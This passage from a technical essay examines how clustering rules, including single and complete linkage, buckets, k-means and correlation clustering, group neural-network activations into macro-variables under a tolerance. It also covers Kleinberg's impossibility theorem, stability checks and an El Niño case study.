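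This is easy to check because a component with m nodes is a clique if it has m(m − 1)/2 edges, and a sample of 1,000 activations requires only 499,500 pairwise comparisons.

On prompt A, three of the six activations in the earlier example gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, one gave it 0.6 and two gave it 0.2. The table shows what happens as the tolerance grows.

| Tolerance | Is ~ε transitive? | Cells |
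|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Yes | {0.9, 0.9, 0.9}, {0.6}, {0.2, 0.2} |
| 0.3 to just under 0.4 | Yes | {0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6}, {0.2, 0.2} |
| 0.4 to just under 0.7 | No | None, because 0.6 is near both 0.9 and 0.2 |
| 0.7 or more | Yes | All six together |

If ~ε is transitive and gives more than one cell, the cells are separated by gaps wider than ε in which no activation's effect falls. Transitivity also requires every group to have a diameter of at most ε. For example, in a sample with probabilities of 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.90 and a tolerance of 0.10, there is a wide gap below 0.90, but the lower three form a chain that isn't a clique, because 0.50 and 0.66 differ by 0.16.

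Adding data to a sample can close a gap and break transitivity. At a tolerance of 0.10, a sample with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.66 has two cells. Adding an activation with 0.58 joins them, because 0.58 is within 0.10 of both, but 0.50 and 0.66 are still too far apart to be equivalent. Removing activations can't break transitivity, because a relation that is transitive on a sample is also transitive on every subset of it. A small sample is therefore more likely to pass the test than the larger set it came from.

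Small samples also have gaps by chance, even when the underlying distribution has none. If the probability of "Paris" is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the widest space between neighbouring values averages about 0.051 in a sample of 100 activations and about 0.001 in a sample of 10,000. At a tolerance of 0.01, the smaller sample would almost certainly appear to have several classes, while the larger one would almost certainly form a single component.

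If a researcher picks a range in advance and finds none of 1,000 randomly chosen activations in it, up to about 0.3% of all activations may still fall there, at the 95% confidence level. At that upper limit, about thirty of the next 10,000 activations would fall in the range, and one can be enough to link two cells. The evidence is weaker if the researcher picks the range because it looks empty. Whether language models have gaps that persist with more data is an empirical question.

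### When the effects are only estimates

If we estimate the effects by sampling, the errors in the estimates add to the tolerance. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. His agent must choose between abstractions, which are ways of grouping its past experiences into states. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Majeed calls two abstractions similar if the values they assign to each available action differ by at most ε in every situation.

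The agent doesn't know the true values, so it compares estimates. Suppose that each estimate is within ε of the truth. If Ê(x) is the estimate of E(x), the argument in the notation of effects is:

D(E(x), E(y)) ≤ D(E(x), Ê(x)) + D(Ê(x), Ê(y)) + D(Ê(y), E(y)) ≤ ε + ε + ε = 3ε

If each estimate is within ε of its true value and the two estimates are within ε of each other, the true values can differ by as much as 3ε. In the earlier refusal example, 10,000 answers determine each rate to within roughly one percentage point, so if the measured rates are one point apart, the true rates could be about three points apart.

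Across a chain of n steps between estimates, the true effects at the two ends can differ by at most (n + 2)ε, not 3nε, because the triangle inequality needs the true effects only at the ends. With one step, this is Majeed's 3ε.

### Transitive versions are not unique

Majeed calls the failure of transitivity "a serious issue" because his algorithm chooses between abstractions using orderings that depend on transitivity. He restores transitivity by taking the abstractions one at a time and adding each to an existing group if it is similar to every member, or starting a new group if no existing one fits. He does not rigorously prove that the algorithms in this part of his thesis work.

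Spork and colleagues show that a system may have no single largest transitive ε-bisimulation. Without the transitivity requirement, there is always a largest one, which is the union of all ε-bisimulations on the system. In their example with three states s, t and u, one transitive ε-bisimulation groups s with t, and another groups t with u. Neither grouping is better than the other, and no transitive ε-bisimulation can include both pairs, because it would also have to relate s to u, which are too different. They also show that deciding whether a transitive ε-bisimulation relates two states is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

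The activations a, b and c have the same structure as these three states. If we apply Majeed's procedure to the activations in order of increasing probability, at a tolerance of 0.10, it groups the ones with probabilities 0.50 and 0.58 and leaves the one with 0.66 alone. In the opposite order, it groups 0.66 and 0.58 and leaves 0.50 alone.

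## How do different clustering rules divide the same activations?

Seven activations are enough to make the common clustering rules disagree. Suppose that a model has only two answers, and that patching in the seven activations gives "Paris" probabilities of 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42, 0.70 and 0.78. Each probability below also stands for the activation that produces it. Neighbours are 0.08 apart, except for the gap of 0.28 between 0.42 and 0.70. With a tolerance of 0.10, five of the 21 pairs are near (within the tolerance) and the other sixteen are unlike.

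Near-equality isn't transitive here, because 0.18 is near both 0.10 and 0.26, which are 0.16 apart. It stays non-transitive at every tolerance from 0.08 to just under 0.68. Any partition of the seven activations must therefore separate some near pairs or join some pairs that aren't near. Researchers may also want a rule that gives a single answer and doesn't depend on the order of the data or where a grid starts.

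| Rule | Cells | Largest diameter | What the rule lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage, up to 0.10 | {0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42}, {0.70, 0.78} | 0.32 | A bound on the diameter |
| Complete linkage, up to 0.10 | {0.70, 0.78} and one of three divisions of the rest | 0.08 | Independence from order |
| Buckets starting at 0 | {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26}, {0.34}, {0.42}, {0.70, 0.78} | 0.08 | Independence from the origin |
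| Buckets starting at 0.05 | {0.10}, {0.18}, {0.26, 0.34}, {0.42}, {0.70}, {0.78} | 0.08 | Independence from the origin |
| K-means with three groups | {0.70, 0.78} and one of two divisions of the rest | 0.16 | A bound on the diameter, and uniqueness |
| Closest equivalence relation | {0.70, 0.78} and one of five divisions of the rest | 0.08 or 0.16 | Uniqueness, and a bound on the diameter |

### Single linkage

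Single linkage starts with each activation in its own cell and repeatedly merges the two cells whose closest members are nearest to each other. If it stops once the closest members of different cells are more than 0.10 apart, its cells are the connected components of the graph of near pairs, so it computes the transitive closure of the nearness relation.

The first five activations end up in one cell, which groups six unlike pairs together. Setting the macro-variable to this cell's value could give "Paris" any of five probabilities from 0.10 to 0.42, so the value is ambiguous in the same way as medium cholesterol. Two more activations, at 0.52 and 0.61, would fill the remaining gap and put all nine in a single cell with a diameter of 0.68.

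Statisticians call this behaviour chaining. *On the properties of α-unchaining single linkage hierarchical clustering* (2014) reports a proof that no method in a family of close variants of single linkage corrects it stably.

Single linkage does give a unique answer. If two equivalence relations both keep every near pair together, their intersection is an equivalence relation that does too. So there is a smallest such relation, which is the transitive closure of nearness.

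There may be no single coarsest grouping that keeps every unlike pair of activations apart, as in Spork and colleagues' three-state example. When there isn't, a rule that caps cluster diameter has to choose one of several groupings that cannot be made any coarser.

### Complete linkage with a cap

Complete linkage measures the distance between two cells by their most distant members. If it stops before any merge would exceed 0.10, every cell's diameter is within the tolerance. On the seven activations, five pairs tie at 0.08. Once two of the first five have merged, adding a neighbour would give a diameter of 0.16, so no cell has more than two members. The result depends on which of the tied pairs merge first:

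- {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26, 0.34}, {0.42}
- {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26}, {0.34, 0.42}
- {0.10}, {0.18, 0.26}, {0.34, 0.42}

The pair {0.70, 0.78} forms in every case. Average linkage, which uses the mean distance between the members of two cells, gives the same three results because the mean distance from a pair to its neighbour is 0.12. Majeed also gets these results by adding items one at a time, placing each in any group whose members are all similar to it.

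On a computer, rounding can break the tie. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.42 − 0.34 comes out slightly smaller than the other four differences, and 0.18 − 0.10 is the next smallest, so a program that merges the closest pair first leaves 0.26 alone.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause the same problem. If the third activation's probability is 0.259, complete linkage pairs it with the activation at 0.18 and leaves the one at 0.10 alone, but if it is 0.261, complete linkage pairs it with the activation at 0.34 and leaves the one at 0.42 alone. This change of 0.002 in one effect alters every cell among the first five activations. If we estimated that effect from 10,000 sampled answers, the standard error would be about 0.004, twice the size of the change.

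Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, remove the dependence on order by merging all tied cells at once. They give a five-point example where standard complete linkage produces three different trees, depending on how the points are numbered, while their version always produces the same one. But merging ties together brings chaining back. For three points spaced 1 apart on a line, their versions of single, average and complete linkage all merge all three at distance 1, even though the outer two are 2 apart. On our data, the first five activations would merge in one step, and the diameter would again be 0.32.

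The three activations from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, show that this conflict is unavoidable. Swapping the outer two leaves all the distances unchanged, so a rule that uses only distances must treat them alike. It can group all three, which joins an unlike pair, or keep all three apart, which separates both near pairs. It can also group the outer two without the middle one, which makes both mistakes. It therefore cannot keep either near pair together without joining the unlike pair. Similarly, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that any method that always merges exactly two clusters at a time must sometimes depend on the labels of the points.

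Reinforcement learning research often applies only the cap on differences within a group. In *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) describe η-abstractions, which are groupings where two states may share a group only if a chosen function, such as the long-run reward for each action, differs by at most η between them. States with similar values needn't share a group. Sixteen partitions of the seven activations satisfy this rule at η = 0.10, including the one that puts each activation in its own cell. Le Lan and colleagues also treat a grouping as a distance, which is 0 within a group and 1 between groups. They show that, for any η above zero, the chosen function may be discontinuous with respect to this distance, because two states at distance 0 can still have different values.

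### Buckets

Bucketing divides the range of probabilities into equal-width intervals and puts activations in the same cell when their probabilities fall in the same interval. With buckets 0.10 wide starting at 0, 0.10 and 0.18 share a cell, and so do 0.70 and 0.78. When the buckets start at 0.05, both pairs split up, and only 0.26 and 0.34 share a cell. The only cell that appears in both partitions is {0.42}.

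If two effects are t apart and t is less than the bucket width w, they share a bucket for a fraction 1 − t/w of the possible bucket origins. For near pairs 0.08 apart and buckets 0.10 wide, that fraction is one in five, so most origins separate most of the near pairs.

Buckets have an advantage over the other rules. An activation's cell depends only on its own effect, so adding activations to the sample never changes the cells of those already in it. The diameter bound also holds automatically if the effect is a single number.

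Bucketing works less well when the effect is a distribution over many tokens. Suppose we bucket the probability of each of ten tokens separately, with a width of 0.10 and a random starting point for each token. Two effects that differ by only 0.01 on every token have a total variation distance of 0.05, which is within the tolerance, but they share all ten buckets only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). That chance falls further if there are more tokens with the same 0.01 difference. Two effects that share all ten buckets can still differ by almost 0.10 on each token, which allows a total variation distance of almost 0.5.

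### K-means

K-means takes the number of groups, k, as an input and searches for the division that minimises the total squared distance between each effect and the mean of its group.

With two groups, the best k-means division of the seven activations is the same as single linkage's. With three groups, {0.70, 0.78} is one group, and the rest can be divided equally well into {0.10, 0.18} and {0.26, 0.34, 0.42} or into {0.10, 0.18, 0.26} and {0.34, 0.42}. With four groups, the three divisions that complete linkage produced tie for best. Four is also the smallest number of groups that keeps every diameter within the tolerance, but the researcher has to work this out separately because k-means doesn't use the tolerance.

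Carlsson and Mémoli (2008) point out in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* that the result also depends on where the algorithm starts. The usual algorithm begins with k guessed means, assigns each effect to the nearest one, recomputes the means and repeats until nothing changes. If it starts from 0.26, 0.70 and 0.78, it stops immediately with the first five activations in one cell and each of the other two in its own cell. The total squared distance is 0.064, compared with 0.0192 for the best division into three cells.

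K-means also depends on how often each effect occurs. If the first five activations each appear a hundred times in the sample and the other two appear once each, the best two groups become {0.10, 0.18, 0.26} and {0.34, 0.42, 0.70, 0.78}, and the second has a diameter of 0.44. Effect equivalence doesn't depend on frequency, because it compares what happens when we set the activation to each value. Single linkage gives the same cells no matter how many times each activation appears.

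A researcher who already knows how many values the macro-variable should have might accept these limitations. But the number may be only a first guess, like the four groups in the El Niño study by Chalupka and colleagues, whereas under exact equivalence the data would have determined it.

### The closest equivalence relation

Another approach allows both kinds of mistake and looks for the partition that makes the fewest in total. Separating a near pair counts as one mistake, and so does joining an unlike pair. Computer scientists call this problem cluster editing or correlation clustering. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Weighted Cluster Editing* traces it to a 1964 paper by Zahn, which solved it for graphs with a special structure.

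The pair {0.70, 0.78} needs no changes. For the other five activations, the minimum is two changes, and five partitions reach it.

| Partition of the first five | Near pairs separated | Unlike pairs joined |
|---|---|---|
| {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26, 0.34}, {0.42} | 0.18 and 0.26; 0.34 and 0.42 | None |
| {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26}, {0.34, 0.42} | 0.18 and 0.26; 0.26 and 0.34 | None |
| {0.10}, {0.18, 0.26}, {0.34, 0.42} | 0.10 and 0.18; 0.26 and 0.34 | None |
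| {0.10, 0.18, 0.26}, {0.34, 0.42} | 0.26 and 0.34 | 0.10 and 0.26 |
| {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26, 0.34, 0.42} | 0.18 and 0.26 | 0.26 and 0.42 |

Any partition of the five activations has to change at least two pairs. The triples 0.10, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.26, 0.34, 0.42 each contain two near pairs and one unlike pair, so a partition must either separate a near pair or group the unlike pair in each triple. The triples share one activation but no pair, so these changes are different. The transitive closure makes six changes, and keeping all five activations apart makes four.

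Complete linkage produces the first three partitions, and the last two match the k-means results for three groups. The rule therefore does not determine whether the macro-variable has three or four values, or where its boundaries lie.

Whether the optimum is unique can also change as the sample grows. If we add an activation at 0.50, the chain has six members and its only optimum is {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26, 0.34}, {0.42, 0.50}. If we add another at 0.58, there are seven tied optima. In general, an evenly spaced chain in which only neighbours are near has one optimum if its length is even, and as many optima as members if its length is odd.

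In the weighted version of the problem, each pair has its own penalty, and a natural choice is how far the pair's difference is from the tolerance. Separating two activations that are 0.08 apart then adds a penalty of 0.02, and joining two that are 0.16 apart adds 0.06. The first three partitions in the table have a total penalty of 0.04, and the last two have 0.08. Weighting removes the last two, which exceed the tolerance, but the first three still tie.

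Seven activations have 877 possible partitions, so a computer can check them all. In general, finding the minimum is NP-hard, so larger samples usually require approximate methods. A simple one picks an activation at random, groups it in a cell with everything near it, and repeats the process with the remaining activations. On the first five, it makes two changes unless it starts with 0.26, the middle one, when it makes three. Different runs can return any of the five optima, so the result also depends on random choices.

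### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

The rules above fail demands that are specific to near-equality. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that clustering faces a more general conflict. He considers any function that takes the distances between a finite set of items and returns a partition, and he asks for three properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
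- Richness: every partition of the items is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within cells and stretching distances between cells doesn't change the partition.

No function has all three properties. Suppose one did. By richness, some set of distances d₁ puts every item in its own cell, and another set d₂ gives a different partition. We can multiply d₂ by a number large enough that each of its distances exceeds the corresponding one in d₁. By scale invariance, this does not change the partition. But every pair of items lies in different cells under d₁, so moving from d₁ to the enlarged distances only stretches distances between cells. By consistency, the enlarged distances must then give the same partition as d₁. They would therefore give two different partitions, which is impossible.

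Single linkage can have any two of the three properties, depending on when it stops.

Single linkage that stops at a fixed distance is rich and consistent but not scale-invariant. Doubling all the distances between our seven activations would put neighbours 0.16 apart, so a threshold of 0.10 would leave each activation in its own cluster.

If single-linkage clustering stops at a fixed number of cells, it is scale-invariant and consistent but not rich, because it can never return any other number of cells.

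If single linkage stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance, it is scale-invariant and rich but not consistent. With a fraction of one half, the largest distance among our seven activations is 0.68, so the threshold is 0.34 and all seven share a cell. If we then squeeze the first five into the range from 0.38 to 0.42 and the other two into the range from 0.70 to 0.71, no distance grows, so consistency requires all seven to stay in one cell. But the largest distance is now 0.33 and the threshold is 0.165, so the gap of 0.28 between the two groups splits the cell.

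Someone looking at the squeezed data would probably divide it into two cells, which is why Kuroda and colleagues call consistency the most contentious of the three axioms. Tightening a cell can reveal smaller cells inside it, and a single partition cannot show both the old cell and the new ones.

Of the three properties in Kleinberg's theorem, scale invariance is the easiest to give up when effects are measured by total variation. A difference of 0.08 in the probability of a refusal matters just as much when the rest of the sample spans a range of 0.1 as when it spans 0.9. Single linkage with a fixed tolerance satisfies the other two properties, richness and consistency, so the theorem doesn't rule out using it to define a macro-variable. But none of the three properties limits the diameter of a cell, so the macro-variable's value can still be ambiguous.

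### Weaker axioms and nested partitions

One response to Kleinberg is to weaken richness. If the number of cells k is fixed in advance, it makes sense to require only that every partition into k cells be possible, a property called k-richness. *Characterizing Properties for Q-Clustering* (2012) notes that single linkage satisfies k-richness, scale invariance and consistency together. In *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, Zadeh (2012) also relaxes one of Kleinberg's axioms to obtain a consistent set, then finds further properties that only single linkage satisfies. He hopes that listing which properties each method satisfies will help people choose a method for their task, rather than show that one method is best.

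Another response is to change the output. Carlsson and Mémoli replace the single partition with a hierarchy, which gives a partition for every scale r and in which cells can only merge as r grows. They prove that exactly one method satisfies a short list of requirements. Apart from keeping the same set of items, the requirements are:

- Two items on their own, a distance δ apart, merge exactly at scale δ.
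- Nothing merges at a scale below the smallest distance in the data.
- If we map one data set into another without lengthening any distance, items that shared a cell at some scale still share one at that scale after the mapping.

The method is single linkage. The proof in their 2008 paper has two halves.

Suppose two activations are at most r apart. We can map a data set of two items exactly r apart onto them without increasing any distance. The two items share a cell at scale r, so the two activations do too. The same is true of each consecutive pair in a chain with steps of at most r, so the whole chain shares a cell.

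For the other half, we collapse each set of activations connected by such chains into a single item. Activations from different sets are more than r apart, so we can define distances between the items that are all greater than r without lengthening any original distance. By the second requirement, no two items share a cell at scale r. By the third requirement, activations that share a cell before the collapse still share one afterward, so activations from different sets cannot share a cell at scale r.

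Anyone who accepts the three requirements must therefore accept chaining. Complete linkage fails the third. Suppose A and B are 3 apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. At scale 3.5, complete linkage joins A and B. If we shorten the distance between A and C to 2, it joins A and C first, and B is left out because it is 4 from C. Carlsson and Mémoli treat this as a defect. We should expect it for a macro-variable with a capped diameter, since an activation that can be grouped with either of two others can't always be grouped with both.

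Carlsson and Mémoli also show that single linkage is stable, meaning that a small change in the distances changes the scales at which cells merge by at most the same amount. They find it "seemingly paradoxical" that single linkage has the best theoretical properties while practitioners usually choose average or complete linkage.

Other methods are possible if the third requirement applies only to mappings that never send two different items to the same item. For example, we can break up every cell with fewer than m members and treat its members as outliers. With m = 3 and a scale of 0.10, the first five activations would stay in one cell, and 0.70 and 0.78 would each have their own.

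In the hierarchy for our seven activations, each activation is its own cell below a scale of 0.08. From 0.08 to just under 0.28 there are two cells, {0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42} and {0.70, 0.78}, and from 0.28 there is one. Carlsson and Mémoli suggest that a partition that persists over a long range of scales probably reflects real structure, though what counts as long depends on the problem. By that standard the two-cell partition looks like a good candidate, but the larger cell's diameter is 0.32, more than any scale at which the partition occurs.

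Kuroda and colleagues stay closer to Kleinberg. They keep only the nested cells, without the scales at which they merge, and restate his axioms for hierarchies. Consistency now requires that if some cells of the hierarchy form a partition, and we make each of them tighter and further from the others, they all remain in the hierarchy, though new cells may appear inside them. The restated axioms no longer conflict, even when we also require that labels don't matter. Single linkage satisfies all of these requirements if it merges all tied cells at once, but complete linkage, average linkage and three other standard kinds don't, even with ties merged this way.

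However, Kuroda and colleagues construct infinitely many methods that satisfy the axioms, including pairs whose cells cannot all fit into one hierarchy. Under one of these methods, a group qualifies only if each member is closer to every other member than to anything outside the group. In our data, {0.70, 0.78} qualifies because its members are 0.08 apart and at least 0.28 from everything else. The first five activations don't qualify as a group because 0.42 is closer to 0.70 than to 0.10. Pairs within the chain don't qualify either, because 0.18 is as close to 0.26 as it is to 0.10. If the lowest probability were 0.11 instead of 0.10, {0.11, 0.18} would qualify.

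All methods that satisfy the axioms accept groups that are separated widely enough from the other items. Each method has a threshold, which may depend on the size of the group, and accepts any group whose largest internal distance divided by its smallest distance to an outsider is below that threshold. This ratio is about 0.29 for {0.70, 0.78} and 1.14 for the first five activations. But the thresholds can be arbitrarily strict, so for any given data set, some method that satisfies all the axioms returns only the single items and the whole set.

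## How can one tell whether a macro-variable is stable?

Clustering rules disagree even on seven activations, so a researcher who reports a macro-variable should also report how much of it stays the same under a different clustering choice. To do this, the researcher should compute the range of tolerances over which a cell stays the same, the agreement between partitions of resampled data, the agreement between clustering rules, and the pairs that every acceptable partition groups together. We can again use the seven activations with "Paris" probabilities of 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42, 0.70 and 0.78 as an example.

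### The range of tolerances

Under single linkage, each cell exists over one unbroken range of tolerances, from the longest step needed to chain its members together up to the distance between the cell and the nearest activation outside it. The cell {0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42} lasts from 0.08 to just under 0.28, a range of 0.20.

Whether a range of 0.20 is long depends on the sample size, because small samples often have wide gaps by chance. Suppose n probabilities fall independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As the tolerance grows, single linkage leaves two cells once it reaches the second-widest gap between neighbours, and one cell once it reaches the widest. The probability that the two cells last over a range of tolerances longer than L is (1 − L)ⁿ. With seven activations and a range of 0.20, this is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so about one in five samples with no real groups would have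 a two-cell range at least as long as ours. With 100 activations, even a range of 0.05 would arise by chance in only about 0.6% of samples.

The range of tolerances also depends on the scale used to measure effects. In a model with two answers, the difference between the two logits equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, the widest gap among the first five activations is 0.68, between 0.10 and 0.18, and the distance from 0.42 to 0.70 is 1.17. The five-member cell's range therefore ends at 1.7 times the tolerance at which it starts, compared with 3.5 times for probabilities. A researcher could make the cell look more or less stable by switching scales, so it's best to fix the scale beforehand.

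Complete linkage, which limits a cell's diameter, also produces the five-member cell, but only when the limit is at least 0.32 and less than 0.68, however ties are broken. It therefore groups the five activations only if the researcher accepts effects 0.32 apart as nearly the same.

### Agreement between resampled data sets

If a partition reflects something about the network, a second sample of activations should give roughly the same one. As von Luxburg (2010) explains in *Clustering Stability*, the usual procedure is:

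1. Make many altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise.
2. Cluster each copy with the same rule and settings.
3. Compare each pair of results on the items that both contain.
4. Average the distances between them. This average is the instability of the rule at those settings.

Step 3 needs a distance between partitions. The minimal matching distance is the smallest share of items that would have to change cells to turn one partition into the other. The pair-counting distance is the share of item pairs that are in the same cell in one partition but in different cells in the other.

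The simplest check leaves out one activation at a time. With single linkage and a tolerance of 0.10, leaving out 0.26 breaks the chain and gives {0.10, 0.18}, {0.34, 0.42} and {0.70, 0.78}. On the six remaining activations, this differs from the original partition on four of the fifteen pairs, and two of the six activations would have to change cells for the two partitions to match. Leaving out 0.18 or 0.34 also breaks the chain, but leaving out any of the other four does not. At a tolerance of 0.20, the two-cell partition survives all seven deletions, because they leave gaps of at most 0.16 within a cell.

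If the altered copies are nearly identical to the original, every rule looks stable, and if the subsamples are too small, they lose the structure that the researcher was looking for. Von Luxburg says that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice. She also notes that raw instability rises with the number of groups, even on data that has no groups. Some researchers therefore divide it by the instability on artificial data without structure, made by shuffling each coordinate separately, and choose the number of groups with the lowest ratio. In her experience this correction often made no difference, though she had not studied it thoroughly.

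Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)*, present software that repeatedly draws two subsamples, clusters both and scores how well the two clusterings agree on the points they share. It also trains a classifier to predict the cells of one subsample and tests its predictions against a clustering of the held-out data. The researchers include this second test because stability is necessary but not sufficient. Simple partitions are often very stable without being informative, and a rule that puts everything in one cell is perfectly stable on any data.

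Resampling may also fail to narrow down the number of clusters. In a text-clustering experiment, *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) compared an original clustering with 100 others, each made from 80% of the data, from 80% of the embedding dimensions or with a different random seed. Agreement dipped slightly at three clusters, but stayed within one standard deviation of the other values, and it hardly changed beyond ten clusters, so stability alone gave no strong reason to reject any number of clusters.

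### Agreement between clustering rules

The adjusted Rand index measures how far two partitions agree beyond what chance would produce. Of the N pairs of items, let A be the number that the first partition joins, B the number that the second joins, and S the number that both join. If we shuffled the items at random while keeping the cell sizes, we would expect both to join AB/N pairs. The index is:

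ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

It is 1 when the partitions are identical and averages 0 under random shuffling. The seven activations form 21 pairs, so we can work out each value by hand.

| Partitions compared | Share of pairs treated alike | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage at 0.10, and k-means with two groups | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single linkage, and complete linkage with 0.42 left alone | 0.62 | 0.26 |
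| Complete linkage with 0.42 left alone, and with 0.26 left alone | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Complete linkage with 0.42 left alone, and with 0.10 left alone | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Buckets starting at 0, and buckets starting at 0.05 | 0.86 | −0.07 |

The last row shows why the adjustment is necessary. The two bucketings agree on 86% of the pairs only because both keep most activations apart. One joins two pairs and the other joins one, and no pair is joined in both. The complete-linkage rows compare a rule with itself, but merging tied pairs in a different order can still lower the index to 0.22, slightly less than the agreement between complete and single linkage.

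Perfect agreement between clustering rules is weak evidence that the cells are good macro-variable values. Single linkage and k-means with two groups, for example, agree completely on a cell whose diameter is more than three times the tolerance. Agreement is stronger evidence when the rules make different mistakes, as when only one of them limits the diameter.

### Pairs that stay together under every admissible choice

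A researcher can also list every partition they would accept, rather than picking one, and sort pairs of activations into those that share a cell in all of these partitions, in only some, or in none.

For example, we might accept any partition whose cells have diameters of at most 0.10 and can't merge without exceeding that limit. Three partitions of the seven activations qualify, the same three that complete linkage produces. The activations at 0.70 and 0.78 are together in all three. The sixteen pairs that differ by more than 0.10 are never together. The other four pairs, the neighbours in the chain, are together in some partitions and apart in others. The researcher can claim that 0.70 and 0.78 belong together and leave the four doubtful pairs undecided.

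Being together in every admissible partition is an equivalence relation, because if x and y always share a cell, and so do y and z, then x and z always share one too. The relation therefore divides the activations into cells of its own, and none of them has a larger diameter than the admissible cells that contain it. However, these cells can be very small. Here, five of the six contain a single activation. Adding partitions can only split the cells further, and a single odd choice can split many of them. If we also accept buckets that start at 0.05, which separate 0.70 from 0.78, every cell contains a single activation.

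Requiring a pair to share a cell in most partitions, rather than all of them, softens the rule but brings back the problem of non-transitivity. Wycik and colleagues compute similar frequencies in their consensus matrix, which records how often each pair lands in the same cluster across subsamples. Among the three admissible partitions, 0.10 and 0.18 share a cell twice, 0.18 and 0.26 share one once, and 0.10 and 0.26 never do, so "together in at least a third of the partitions" is not transitive. The drift is bounded in the same way as before. If x and y share a cell in at least 90% of partitions, and so do y and z, then x and z share one in at least 80%.

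### Partitions that are stable without any groups

A clustering rule can give the same partition every time even when the data has no groups. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) study rules that minimise an objective, as k-means minimises squared distance. They prove that such a rule is stable if the objective has a unique best partition for the underlying distribution and the rule approaches the best possible value as the sample grows.

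With probability at least 1 − δ, a large enough sample gives a partition within a small distance η of the best one. The distance between the partitions from two samples is at most the sum of their distances to the best one. On average, that sum is at most 2(η + δ), which we can make as small as we like by taking more data. The proof doesn't require the cells to correspond to groups.

Their simplest example is a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any k, the unique best k-means partition is k intervals of equal width, so k-means is stable for every k. Suppose a network's "Paris" probabilities are spread this way. With three groups, k-means on a large sample will put the boundaries close to 1/3 and 2/3 every time. A researcher who resampled the data would find a highly reproducible macro-variable with three values, even though it puts activations with probabilities of 0.32 and 0.34,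 which have almost the same effect, into different groups.

Instability can be just as misleading. Ben-David and colleagues consider a variable spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With three groups, k-means must split one interval, and the two splits are equally good, so different samples give different results. If the second interval has slightly more weight than the first, the data still have two obvious groups, but splitting the second interval becomes the unique best choice, so the three-group partition is stable.

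Von Luxburg later qualified the result. The theorem assumes an idealised k-means that always finds the best partition, whereas the real algorithm starts from random centres and can stop at a worse one. She reports a proof that, for two well-separated bell curves on a line and a suitable way of choosing the starting centres, the real algorithm is stable with two groups but unstable with three, splitting one curve about half the time and the other curve the rest of the time. From results like this she draws a "cautiously optimistic picture" in which too many groups tend to cause instability, the right number tends to be stable, and too few can be stable or unstable.

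That optimism applies to data with well-separated groups, not to the evenly spread example. K-means stops only when each centre is at the middle of its cell and each boundary is halfway between two centres. On evenly spread data, this forces neighbouring cells to have equal widths. With unlimited data and no empty cells, the real algorithm can therefore stop only at the same set of equal intervals.

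Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that the amount of data in a thin band around the cell boundaries limits a partition's instability, because a small shift of a boundary reassigns only the items near it. If the boundaries run through wide gaps, resampling hardly changes the partition. But they also give examples of stable partitions whose boundaries cross dense regions, so a researcher who wants to claim a gap should count the activations near the boundary.

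### The El Niño study

Chalupka and colleagues applied several checks of this kind when they looked for El Niño in Pacific climate data. Their 13,140 wind maps and 13,140 temperature maps cover the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each map is a grid of 9 by 55 values, averaged over a week. The maps overlap, since the averaging window moves forward a day at a time. The procedure has four steps:

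1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, minimising the squared error. Its prediction estimates the average temperature map that goes with that wind.
2. Cluster these predictions. Each cluster is a state of the wind macro-variable.
3. For each temperature map, measure the distance to its near neighbours among the maps that occurred with each wind state. A short distance means that such a map is common in that state.
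4. Cluster these lists of distances. Each cluster is a state of the temperature macro-variable.

So the method groups wind maps only by the temperatures that tend to occur with them. With four states for each variable, one temperature state showed the warm tongue of water that marks El Niño, and another showed the cold tongue that marks La Niña. The researchers checked these labels against the official definition, which the method had not used. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño state were more than 0.5°C above normal in the region the definition covers, and about 85% of those in the La Niña state were more than 0.5°C below. The El Niño state occurred only with unusually westerly winds near the equator. Those winds occurred with El Niño a quarter of the time and with a milder warm state otherwise.

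Chalupka and colleagues call the choice of four states "rather arbitrary", so they repeated the procedure with every number from 2 to 16. Two or three states were too few to isolate El Niño. With more than four, the best El Niño state matched the official definition well, and the match improved slowly as the number of states grew. The El Niño states from the different runs were nested, each strictly inside the one before, and so were the La Niña states.

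This result is weaker evidence for a distinct El Niño state than it looks, because a continuum can produce the same pattern. If k-means divides a temperature spread evenly between 0 and 1 into k groups, the warmest group contains everything above 1 − 1/k, so the warmest groups for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on are nested too. The share of the warmest group above 0.9 rises from 20% with two groups to 40% with four and 100% with ten. The nesting does show that the warmest maps stay together whatever the number of states, but it doesn't show where El Niño ends, and that boundary moves whenever the number of states changes.

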